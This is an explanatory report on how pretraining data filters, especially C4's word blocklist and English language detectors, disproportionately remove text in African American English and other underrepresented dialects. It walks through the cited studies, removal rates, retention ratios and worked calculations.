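# Content filtering in pretraining data and its effect on underrepresented English dialects

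## What pretraining filters do and which Englishes they may remove

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now contains trillions of tokens. Most open corpora come largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is useless for building an English model because it is in other languages or consists of spam, pornography, or notices copied across thousands of sites. Developers therefore run it through a series of filters, which are rules or models that determine which pages stay. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied two well-known filtering recipes to a sample of Common Crawl. The recipe for a corpus called RefinedWeb kept only 13% of the text, and the stricter DCLM-Baseline recipe kept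 2.1%.

Several studies have found that pretraining filters remove pages resembling African American English more often than pages in mainstream English, the standard written variety. Whether this makes models work worse for people who speak the dialect is a separate question that is harder to answer.

### One page, stage by stage

Suppose a woman in Memphis writes a blog post about a family cookout, partly in African American English and with a couple of swear words, and Common Crawl's software copies the page. Developers then process the page in different ways, but most pipelines draw on the same few stages.

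The check that needs the least computing uses a list of URLs to remove fraudulent and pornographic sites before their text is processed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses a list of 4.6 million domains and reports that commonly used lists also blocked popular blogging platforms. This step could therefore remove the cookout post regardless of its wording. If the post remains, text extraction removes the page's menus, adverts and footers, leaving the main text.

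Language identification then scores how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline removes pages that score below a cutoff. Cutoffs vary widely. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports a cutoff of 0.5, and RefinedWeb used 0.65. C4, a corpus from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, used 0.99 with a different detector, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). This stage removes a lot of text. When Mohri and colleagues tried three filters separately, the English filter left the least text, 28.2%. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of pages pass a 0.65 cutoff. Developers presumably want most of that loss.

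The next filters are rules of thumb, or heuristics, that catch pages that are hardly prose because they are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. One common rule requires at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with". C4's rules also drop every line that does not end in a punctuation mark and every page with fewer than five sentences, so they can remove posts written like text messages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such rules as still common near the start of a pipeline, but Beam's developers sort pages by subject first and fit the rules to each subject. They were concerned about technical writing rather than dialect, but dialect could be affected in the same way, because a rule that suits one kind of writing can misfire on another.

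The swear words matter at the stage meant to remove obscene or abusive text. C4 uses a word blocklist and deletes any page that contains a listed word. *Dolma* instead describes using a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive a text appears, to remove individual sentences that score above 0.4. C4's filter might therefore delete the blogger's entire post over a joke about an uncle's cooking, while Dolma's might delete one sentence or nothing.

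A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles examples that its developers chose as good. For the open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the good examples were instructions with answers, plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots, while the bad ones were a sample of web text that had already passed lighter filters. A low score does not always mean removal. The Olmo developers sort pages into twenty quality bands within each topic, and in their example the bottom 40% of pages are dropped while the top 5% appear in the corpus seven times. *CCNet* (2019) uses an older approach, grouping pages by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts them. *Dolma* says in a footnote that "quality filter" is a poor name for all these filters, and calls the criteria behind them "inherently ideological".

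Deduplication removes repeated text, which wastes training compute and encourages a model to memorise. In the Olmo pipeline, earlier stages cut the web collection from 252.6 billion pages to about 38.8 billion, and deduplication then cut it to 9.7 billion. Deduplication has no obvious bearing on dialect, except that some dialect text, especially song lyrics, appears on many sites.

Pipelines differ in the order of their stages and in which stages they include. *Olmo 3* puts deduplication before the quality classifier, and *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies before it applies a URL list. RefinedWeb's developers used no machine-learned filter apart from language identification. They said such filters risk adding undesirable biases, and cited the 2021 study of C4.

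### The Englishes at issue

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Millions of people in the United States speak it. Not all African Americans do, and some of its speakers are not African American (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016; Deas, Vente and colleagues, *Data Caricatures*, 2025). Researchers also call it AAE, AAL or AAVE.

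Non-speakers of African American English often mistake its grammar for carelessness. In "he be driving", for example, "be" marks a habitual action, so the sentence means that he is usually driving, or drives a lot. A speaker who means that he is driving right now says "he driving", and using "be" there would be a mistake in the dialect. Mainstream English needs an adverb such as "usually" to make the same distinction.

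"He driving" also lacks the copula, the linking verb "is". Speakers of African American English can drop it roughly where mainstream English can contract it, so "he's at home" corresponds to "he at home". They keep it in "I know where he is", which mainstream speakers don't contract to "I know where he's".

Negative concord is the use of several negative words to express a single negation. Deas and colleagues found an example in a lyric in C4, "None of my cars ain't rented", meaning none of them is a rental. Spanish requires negative concord in many sentences. All three constructions are rare in edited prose, which is one reason a statistical filter might treat them as signs of bad or foreign text.

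Hispanic-aligned English is a much looser label. It comes from a statistical model that links words to neighbourhoods, and it covers any English the model associates with largely Hispanic ones. It does not correspond neatly to any particular variety that linguists describe, such as Chicano English.

Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English belong to what *DiaLLM* (2026), following linguists, calls the "Outer Circle", places where English arrived under colonial rule and is still used alongside other languages in schools, courts and offices. These countries have large English-speaking populations but contribute little text to the archive. In a sample of C4 pages, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* traced 51.3% to servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. The true gap is probably smaller, since many Indian and Nigerian sites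 are hosted on American servers, but it would have to be far smaller not to matter.

English-based creoles are a borderline case. Languages such as Hawai'i Creole and Nigerian Pidgin take most of their words from English but have their own grammars, and linguists usually class them as separate languages. On that view, a filter that removes them from an English corpus is working correctly. Yet many speakers move between creole and local English within one conversation, and creoles are hard for software to distinguish from dialects. Deas and colleagues report a passage of Hawai'i Creole that a reader could mistake for African American English online. One C4 text they list as hip hop lyrics begins with the Nigerian Pidgin "You go dey hear", in which "go" marks the future and "dey" marks an action in progress.

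### Finding dialect in unlabelled text

Web pages don't have labels for their authors' dialects, and collections with reliable labels are tiny. For example, *DiaLLM* got about 1.6 million tokens, after cleaning, from the Indian part of the International Corpus of English, a standard reference collection. Researchers who want to know how filtering affects a dialect across billions of pages therefore have to estimate which pages contain it.

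Most studies rely on the dialect-alignment classifier that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016. They took geotagged American tweets from 2013 and matched each to its census block group, which has about 600 to 3,000 residents. For each user, they averaged the population shares of four groups (non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian) across the places that user tweeted from. After dropping retweets, tweets with links, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

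The model then assumes a simple story about where tweets come from. Each of the four groups has a topic, which is just a list of words with a probability for each. Every tweet has its own mixture of the four topics, written θ, which tends to resemble the census shares π of its author but can depart from them:

θ ~ Dirichlet(α × π), with α = 10

The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over mixtures, and α controls how closely a tweet must follow its author's neighbourhood. For each word in the tweet, the model picks a topic according to θ and then a word according to that topic. Fitting the model means finding the word probabilities that best explain the tweets. The spelling "talmbout" (talking about) is about 810 times as probable under the African American topic as outside it. Because θ can differ from π, a tweet in mainstream words from a mostly Black neighbourhood still scores low on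 the African American topic.

Once fitted, the model needs no location and estimates four proportions for any text from its words alone. They indicate whose neighbourhoods' vocabulary the text resembles, not the author's race. The model ignores word order and so cannot recognise habitual "be" as a construction, so Blodgett and colleagues checked the grammar separately. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users the model aligned with African American English as in tweets by those it aligned with white users. "Done" as a marker of completed action ("I done laughed so hard") was about 9 times as frequent.

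The model has four topics because an early version with only two put Spanish words into the African American topic. The fourth topic, labelled "Asian", did not work as planned. It collected Spanish and other foreign words, and its correlation with users' census shares was only 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the others. Later studies tend to treat it as "other".

Another concern is that the model used to label web pages by dialect was built from 2013 tweets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* applied it to C4 and gave each page the label with the highest probability. Other studies have since used the model on web pages, though some accept a page as African American English only above a probability of 0.8. Native speakers who checked a sample of the C4 pages the model flagged found dialect features in fewer than half.

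Grammatical-feature detectors look for constructions instead of vocabulary. Deas and colleagues used one called CGEdit, which covers 17 constructions, including the three described above. This approach is closer to what linguists mean by a dialect, but Southern white English shares some of these features. Deas and colleagues trusted CGEdit only to show trends across large collections, not to classify single pages.

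Speakers' judgments are the best evidence on any one text. For the same study, three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics rated 1,054 texts and agreed well on whether a text showed features of the dialect (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also noticed things no detector would, such as company accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. But C4 alone has 365 million pages, too many to rate by hand. In practice, researchers use ratings to check the automatic labels, and nearly every large-scale figure on dialect in pretraining data relies on the 2016 classifier.

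### Removal rate, retention ratio and perplexity

A group's removal rate is the share of its documents that a filter deletes. The retention ratio is the share of dialect documents that the filter keeps, divided by the share of mainstream documents that it keeps. A ratio of 1 means the filter keeps the same share of both, and a ratio below 1 means it deletes a larger share of the dialect documents.

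C4's word blocklist gives a worked case. It removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English, so the retention ratio is

(1 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.062) = 0.58 / 0.938 ≈ 0.62

For Hispanic-aligned English, which had a removal rate of 32%, the retention ratio is about 0.72. The same figures also show that pages in African American English were nearly seven times as likely to be removed (42 divided by 6.2). Removal rates better describe how a filter behaves, while the retention ratio better describes its effect on the corpus.

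Gaps can be much smaller than this. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) inferred where websites came from using their "about" pages, then applied a standard set of heuristic filters. The filters removed 30% of pages from Southern Asia and 29% from South-eastern Asia, against 26% from Northern America. Southern Asian pages were therefore kept at about 0.95 times the Northern American rate. However, a site's country doesn't establish its dialect, since a Mumbai law firm may well write mainstream English.

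Small gaps can still add up because retention ratios multiply along a pipeline, provided that researchers measure each one on the pages that survived the previous stage. Four filters with a ratio of 0.9 each give a combined ratio of 0.66. Neither measure accounts for repetition. If a pipeline keeps every dialect page once and copies the top-scoring mainstream pages seven times, the retention ratio is 1, but the dialect's share of the corpus still shrinks. For pipelines like Olmo's, it would be better to compare the average number of copies per page.

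Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take "He is at home", and suppose a model gives its four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together they make 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Now take "He be at home", keep the other probabilities as they were, and let "be" have a probability of 1/128. The perplexity rises to about 11.3. The numbers are invented, but they show how much one unexpected word can do in a short text.

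Perplexity serves as both a filter and a test in this literature. As a filter, it sorts pages by how well a model trained on, say, Wikipedia predicts them, which puts dialects that are rare in Wikipedia at a disadvantage. As a test, it gauges how well a finished model handles dialect. Test results need some care, since typos or slang unrelated to dialect can also make a text hard to predict, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* warns that perplexity can be at odds with performance on actual tasks.

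### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims about filtering can each be true without the others: that a filter removes dialect text at a higher rate, that the corpus holds little of it, and that the model is worse on it. Discussions of this subject often infer the second from the first and the third from the second.

Researchers can show that a filter removes dialect at a higher rate, without training a model, by running it on texts whose dialect they know or can estimate and comparing removal rates. Apart from errors in the labels, the main weakness of this method is that dialect pages may differ from mainstream pages in subject and genre as well as grammar. According to Deas and colleagues, nearly 15% of the C4 pages that the classifier labelled African American English, before the word blocklist was applied, shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A word blocklist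 would delete many lyrics for their vocabulary even if their grammar were mainstream. The higher removal rate is real whether it results from grammar, subject or genre, but the remedy depends on the cause.

The blocklist seems to explain only part of why C4 contains so little African American English. Deas and colleagues found the dialect in 0.11% of C4 pages without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so restoring every page it removed would raise the share to only about one page in 900. Earlier stages, such as language identification, may account for some of the shortage. Some of it probably also exists on the web before any filtering, because people seldom write down and post everyday conversation in the dialect. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

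The claim that people care about most, that removing a group's text makes models perform worse for that group, has had the least direct testing. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* presents poor performance for minority groups as "a direct consequence" of removing their text, but does not test this with an experiment. There is good evidence of a dialect gap, meaning a difference in performance between dialect and mainstream input with the same meaning. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave current models reasoning problems in African American English and mainstream English, and found weaker results on African American English in every model family. But Yang compared finished models without varying their training corpora, and traced the gap to several stages of development, including training after pretraining.

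A model may also handle African American English well after training on little of it, since the dialect shares most of its words and grammar with mainstream English. Finding out how much text is enough requires training two models that differ only in the filter and giving both the same test in each variety.

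## The word list used to clean C4

Google engineers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they filtered Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They also removed any page with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code, and any line of fewer than three words. They kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that recurred, and checked for English, end punctuation and page length.

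### A list made for search suggestions

The list comes from Shutterstock, a stock photograph company that wanted to keep obscene suggestions from appearing as customers typed a search. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and describes the answer as subjective. The English list has a little over 400 entries, and there are versions in 27 other languages, including Klingon.

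A broad word list does little harm when it filters search suggestions, because users can still type "sex education" if the software doesn't suggest it. When developers use the same list to clean a corpus, they remove every page that contains a match.

*9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023) reports an interview with one of C4's creators that helps explain why the team used a public word list. Nine engineers worked on T5, and none of them was responsible for the data. They didn't want to decide what counted as good web content, and Google would not have let them release their own exclusion list. Using a public list avoided both problems. The creator called it "the best bad option", and described the loss of text by and about marginalised people as "somewhat expected but not intended". Google later used C4 in other models, including LaMDA, which got 12.5% of its training text from it.

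### How the software finds a match

The revision history of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* preserves a copy of the cleaning code. The code goes through a page line by line and discards lines that fail the other tests, such as those without end punctuation. It lowercases each remaining line and searches it for a listed word with a non-letter on either side. It drops the whole page at the first match.

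"Essex" does not trigger the filter, because a letter comes before "sex", but "same-sex marriage" does, because a hyphen is not a letter. A page about a man named Dick is also at risk, because the code converts text to lower case and his name then matches a listed word. A listed word at the very start of a line does not trigger the filter, because no character comes before it. Neither does a swear word on a line without a full stop, because the code has already removed that line. If the Memphis blogger's post included a joke with a swear word, the code would remove only the joke if it was unpunctuated, but the whole post if it was punctuated.

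### Three versions of the corpus

Google's lawyers let the team release only the code for making C4, and running that code cost thousands of dollars. Jesse Dodge and colleagues recreated the corpus for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and published three versions.

| Version | Filters | Documents | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.en.noClean | English check only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
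| C4.en.noBlocklist | everything except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| C4.en | everything | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

The last two versions differ only in whether the word list was applied, so the list removed any page that appears in one but not the other. Most developers publish only the filtered corpus, if they publish anything, so outsiders have to guess what the filters removed. According to the exact counts on the dataset card, the list removed about 28.6 million pages, or 7% of the total.

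Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whose English those pages contained. They thought guessing each author's identity was infeasible and ethically questionable, so they analyzed the language instead, using the dialect-alignment classifier's four labels.

| Label | Removal rate | Retention ratio against White-aligned English | Share of final C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.58 / 0.938 ≈ 0.62 | 0.07% |
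| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.68 / 0.938 ≈ 0.72 | 0.09% |
| Other English | 7.2% | 0.928 / 0.938 ≈ 0.99 | about 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 | 97.8% |

The four removal rates, weighted by group size, average about 6.3%. This is slightly below the 7% calculated from the page counts, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

The percentages imply that the list removed about 185,000 pages labelled African American English and more than 23 million labelled White-aligned. Nearly all the deleted pages were therefore in mainstream English, but African American English had very few pages to begin with and lost a much larger share of them.

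### How far to trust the 42%

Besides the mislabelled pages that native speakers later found, a less obvious problem is that the classifier and the blocklist both work on single words. The classifier learned its vocabulary from tweets, which include swear words. If some of the listed words were more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, a page containing them is more likely to get the African American label, and the blocklist deletes it because of the same words. Part of the 42% could come from this overlap. The blocklist doesn't remove pages that use the dialect's grammar but contain no listed words.

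Researchers could measure how much this matters by masking the listed words and relabelling the pages. I expect the gap would shrink but not close, because it is so large.

 

Later papers usually cite the result without these qualifications. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), for example, cites it as evidence that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ text.

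### What else the list removed

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69% included some clusters of hate speech, and clusters with innocent themes can also contain unpleasant pages. Still, a filter meant for obscenity deleted many pages about other things.

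They also tested which identity words went with deletion, using 22 search patterns for terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "African American". Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, removed) = log [ p(word and removed) / ( p(word) × p(removed) ) ]

A word's score is zero when pages containing it are deleted at the average rate, and rises as they are deleted more often. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity.

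The team then read a random sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They classed 22% and 36% respectively as "non-offensive or non-sexual", which presumably means neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating, as the hyphen rule would predict. The samples are small, and even with 50 pages for each word, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". By the same figures, most of these deleted pages were offensive or sexual, so the list was right about them more often than it was wrong.

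Results from more recent web text are similar. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied Shutterstock's list to samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, looking only at sentences that named a person they could find in Wikidata, a public database. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. It removed a smaller share of mentions of people of post-colonial origin, a group that includes African Americans: 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group.

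The list removed more text that resembles African American English, but it did not remove more text about people of post-colonial origin. Both results can hold because a news report about a Black politician, for example, is usually in mainstream English. They suggest that the list affects dialect through the words people use rather than whom they write about.

### Why harmless pages match

The five listed words that Stranisci and Hardmeier found most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". At least three of these have ordinary uses, in names, medicine and art. A person would rarely misread them in context, but the software compares only the letters. Orr notes that the filter would delete pages even for containing the names of some birds and plants.

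Slurs are harder to filter because their meaning can depend on who is writing. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of content moderation, counts a slur as reclaimed when members of the community that took it back use it to show pride, friendship or belonging. Shutterstock's list includes the form of the n-word that ends in "a", which is common in hip hop and which some Black speakers use among friends. Dodge and colleagues cite research finding that people consider it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

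Better software would not settle every case. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) points out that whether a slur counts as reclaimed depends on the speaker, the observer and the word. People can use a reclaimed word to insult someone in their own group. A web page often gives no clue to its author's identity, so even a careful human reader would have to guess. The list's makers had no reason to consider these distinctions, because a company can leave a slur out of its search suggestions no matter who is typing.

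Deleting whole pages makes each of these errors more expensive, and it puts long pages at greater risk. Suppose that Ruth uses a listed word once in every 5,000 words on average, and Denise once in every 1,250. If the words fall at random, a page of n words survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that any one word is on the list. For a post of 200 words, Ruth's chance of survival is 96% and Denise's is 85%, a retention ratio of 0.89. For an essay of 2,000 words, Ruth's chance falls to 67% and Denise's to 20%, and the ratio is 0.30. Neither of them swears more per word in the essay. A modest difference in habit has become a large difference in what the corpus keeps.

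Real swearing comes in bursts, so the risk grows more slowly with length than this, but the pattern still appears in C4. The list removed 7% of the pages and 21% of the tokens, so a deleted page averaged nearly 1,500 tokens and a surviving one about 430. Genre may explain some of that difference, if erotic stories, for example, tend to be long. A filter that removed only the offending sentences would avoid the length effect almost entirely, but it would leave gaps in the text.

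### What the list catches and what it misses

The case for the list is that Common Crawl contains a great deal of pornography and abuse, and matching words takes almost no effort. If the sampled 31% holds for all the deleted pages, the list removed nearly nine million pages from mainly sexual clusters, and some hate speech. A developer with no time to build a better filter might reasonably accept losing some useful pages to remove that material.

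There is less evidence that the list made T5 a better model. C4's developers trained a model on a version of the corpus with only the English check and none of the other cleaning rules, and it did worse on all seven benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 68.04, against 71.36 with the rules. But the developers dropped all the rules together, including the removal of duplicates and stray menus, so the result can't be credited to the word list. The benchmarks covered skills such as translation and answering questions, and none measured whether the model produced offensive text.

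The list is also easy to get past. A slur with an asterisk or a digit in place of a letter does not match unless that spelling has its own entry. Abuse in polite language does not match either, and Dodge and colleagues give innuendo and microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) as examples. The filter could keep a formal essay arguing that one race is inferior to another, but it would remove a friendly post with one swear word.

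According to Orr, the *Washington Post* found text in C4 from white supremacist and anti-trans sites, along with more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", a word on the list. The matching code may explain some of those instances, since it skips a listed word at the start of a line and would miss the plural "swastikas" unless that was also listed.

The errors were different when Stranisci and Hardmeier tried a list drawn from HateBase, a collection of hate speech terms. That list's most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", and it removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. Shutterstock's list mostly filters sexual language, so developers who adopt it as general protection against harmful text are likely to get less protection from racism than they expect.

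### The claim about models

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build corpora from the web. One of their reasons is that models trained without the deleted text will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, which would make tools such as translation and search less useful to those groups. Orr similarly concludes that models trained on C4 will suppress the existence of marginalised people.

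The inference is plausible, but Dodge and colleagues did not train a model to test it. They were more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they gave a model derived from T5 about 294,000 questions comparing ethnic groups. The model favoured "Jewish" over "Arab", consistent with the more positive words around "Jewish" in C4, but they said this did not establish a causal link.

One documented effect of the list appears in a finished model, T5. Its developers built its token vocabulary from the cleaned corpus, which had almost no listed words left. As a result, T5 has no token for "sex" and processes the word as "s" followed by "ex". This doesn't show that T5 understands the word less well, and it concerns vocabulary rather than dialect.

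Restoring the deleted pages would add so little African American English that the effect on a model's performance in the dialect is hard to predict. A direct test would train one model on C4.en and another on C4.en.noBlocklist, then compare them on text in the dialect. Both corpora have been public since 2021.

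## Language detectors that score some English as not English

Most of the text that an English filter removes is in another language, but some is English. How much English the filter removes, and whose, depends on how it recognises the language and how high a score the developers require.

### How a detector scores a page

Most detectors rely on character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. The three-letter runs in "nothing" are "not", "oth", "thi", "hin" and "ing". Several of these are common in English and rare in Polish, so a text full of them is more likely to be English. Developers use sample texts in each language to estimate how common each run is. *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2017) reports that these samples usually come from Wikipedia, news agencies, and government and legal documents, where dialect seldom appears.

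A popular free detector called langid.py combines these estimates with a formula known as naive Bayes:

p(language | text) ∝ p(language) × Π p(piece | language)

The pieces are the n-grams, ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π means that the detector multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces. It does this for every language it covers, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. FastText, which the builders of many English corpora use, instead adds up learned lists of numbers that stand for the words and n-grams in a text, as *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains. FastText then turns the total into a probability for each language. With either method, anything that looks like another language lowers the English score.

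In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) report that langid.py labelled a tweet beginning "he woke af smart af educated af" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The writer drops the copula, as African American English allows, and uses "af", an online abbreviation that intensifies the word before it. "Af" is also a very common Danish word, meaning "of" or "by", which probably explains the mistake.

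A simplified calculation shows how the confidence gets so high. Suppose a detector covers only English and Danish, looks at whole words, and starts with no preference. Each ordinary English word is 10 times as probable in English as in Danish, while "af" is 500 times as probable in Danish. The seven words quoted above contain four ordinary words and three uses of "af", so the odds of English against Danish are

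10⁴ / 500³ = 10,000 / 125,000,000 = 1 / 12,500

and the detector reports Danish with 99.99% confidence. With nine ordinary words and the same three uses of "af", the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of English, a score of 0.89. A filter with a cutoff of 0.65 would keep that text, and a filter with a cutoff of 0.99 would remove it. With eleven ordinary words, both would keep it. Length therefore protects a text that is mostly in mainstream English, but it does less for one that is in dialect throughout.

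Unusual spellings have a milder effect. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor found spellings such as "partyyyyy" and "watchinf" and abbreviations such as "hml" among the English tweets that langid.py wrongly rejected. Readers easily understand "partyyyyy", but runs of five y's are rare in the training data of a detector trained on Wikipedia.

Names can cause errors even in a recent detector. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, on lines from Common Crawl. GlotLID labelled a list of football tags, including Liverpool and Real Madrid, as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. Pages in two languages are a different problem. The detector correctly identifies part of the page as not English, but a filter that works on whole pages removes the English part too.

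Developers have chosen very different cutoffs, as Lucy and colleagues document:

| Corpus or pipeline | Detector | Minimum English score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | langdetect | 0.99 |
| Multilingual C4 | CLD3 | 0.70 |
| RefinedWeb | fastText | 0.65 |
| CCNet | fastText | 0.50 |
| The Pile | CLD2 | 0.50 |

Detectors spread their scores differently, so a higher cutoff doesn't always remove more pages. Lucy and colleagues ran fastText and langdetect on the same pages. The lowest tenth of fastText's scores fell below 0.68, so RefinedWeb's fastText cutoff of 0.65 would have removed slightly under 10% of the pages. Langdetect gave more than 91% of the pages a score of about 1, so C4's langdetect cutoff of 0.99 would have removed less than 9%.

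### Error rates on tweets

Blodgett and colleagues, who introduced the dialect-alignment classifier, also used it to test language detectors. They selected users whose tweets the classifier strongly aligned with one group. Langid.py labelled 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as non-English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned tweets. Twitter's own detector had a smaller gap, 8.4% against 5.9%. Nearly all of these non-English labels were mistakes. The researchers read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language.

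For langid.py, these figures give a retention ratio of about 0.94 (0.868 / 0.924). This is a much smaller disadvantage than the one created by C4's word list, which has a ratio of 0.62.

Length could have caused some of the gap, since short texts are harder to identify and the tweets most aligned with African American English tended to be short. Blodgett and O'Connor therefore compared tweets of similar length. They ran four detectors on 20,000 tweets, with 2,500 from each group in each of four length bands. The shortest and longest bands gave these results:

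| Detector | Words in tweet | African American-aligned tweets recognised as English | White-aligned tweets recognised as English |
|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 5 or fewer | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| langid.py | more than 15 | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 5 or fewer | 62.8% | 77.9% |
| IBM Watson | more than 15 | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 5 or fewer | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | more than 15 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
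| Twitter | 5 or fewer | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Twitter | more than 15 | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The detectors recognized white-aligned tweets as English more often than African American-aligned tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so length does not explain the whole difference, though it does affect how wide the gap is. The gap was widest in the shortest tweets for three of the four detectors, while langid.py's peaked at 7 points for tweets of six to ten words. Among the longest tweets, langid.py missed 3.8% of African American-aligned tweets and 0.2% of white-aligned ones, a 19-fold difference, yet the retention ratio was still 0.96 because it recognized over 96% of both.

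These error rates are probably too high for web pages, which are usually much longer than tweets. But they could also be too low, because both studies counted a tweet as correct if English was the detector's top choice. A pretraining filter may require an English score of 0.65 or 0.99, and so remove a page even when English is its most probable language.

Even a high error rate in the English filter would not explain why C4 contains so little African American English. Deas and colleagues estimate that the dialect made up 0.11% of pages before the word list removed any. If the English filter had removed half of the dialect's pages and no others, restoring them would raise the share to only about 0.22%.

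### Two attempts at a fairer detector

Blodgett and colleagues also proposed a fix. When langid.py rejects a tweet, their system uses the dialect-alignment classifier and accepts the tweet as English if the African American, Hispanic and white proportions add up to at least 0.9. On tweets from 2014, this raised the share recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5% for African American-aligned tweets and from 96.8% to 99.9% for white-aligned tweets.

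The result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the same classifier to choose the test tweets and to reclassify them as English. A tweet that scores above 0.8 on the African American proportion alone will nearly always reach a combined score of 0.9. The later dataset by Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor is a better test because people labelled its tweets by hand. On that dataset, the repair raised langid.py's recall (the share of English tweets it recognised) from 88.6% to 93.0% and let through almost no extra foreign text. Retraining langid.py on tweets instead gave a recall of 94.0%, and combining the two methods gave 95.7%.

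Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, built a new detector, EquiLID, and concentrated on its training text. They needed examples of English that existing detectors missed, so they looked at each person's tweets as a group. If someone had at least 20 tweets and a detector labelled 95% of them English, they treated all of that person's tweets as English. Across 53 languages, this method found 9.1 million tweets whose label differed from their author's usual language. The detector had been wrong on 98.6% of the 500 they checked. They also added slang dictionaries, the African American English tweets from 2016, and more formal sources to the training text.

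The test set for EquiLID was 984,000 tweets that contained health-related words and came from cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations. Almost all were in English. Langid.py and CLD2 recognised a smaller share of the tweets as English in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. EquiLID did better at every level of the index, and improved recall by 23.9% for Nigeria and 17.4% for India.

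The 95% rule still excludes authors whose English is so far from the mainstream that detectors miss more than one in twenty of their tweets, and these are the kind of authors the method was meant to help. A more inclusive detector can also let in more text in other languages, which a developer who wants a clean English corpus might not accept. On a separate test set, 36% of EquiLID's errors were messages in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Tagalog that it labelled English, often because the writers used the Latin alphabet or mixed in English words.

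### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

Unlike these tests, *AboutMe*, by Lucy and colleagues, used web pages, and it covers far more of the world. The team searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for sites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. From each "about" page they extracted what the site's owner had said about topic, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. Four were the English detectors fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect. The other six were quality filters: five statistical models and a set of rules of thumb that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model.

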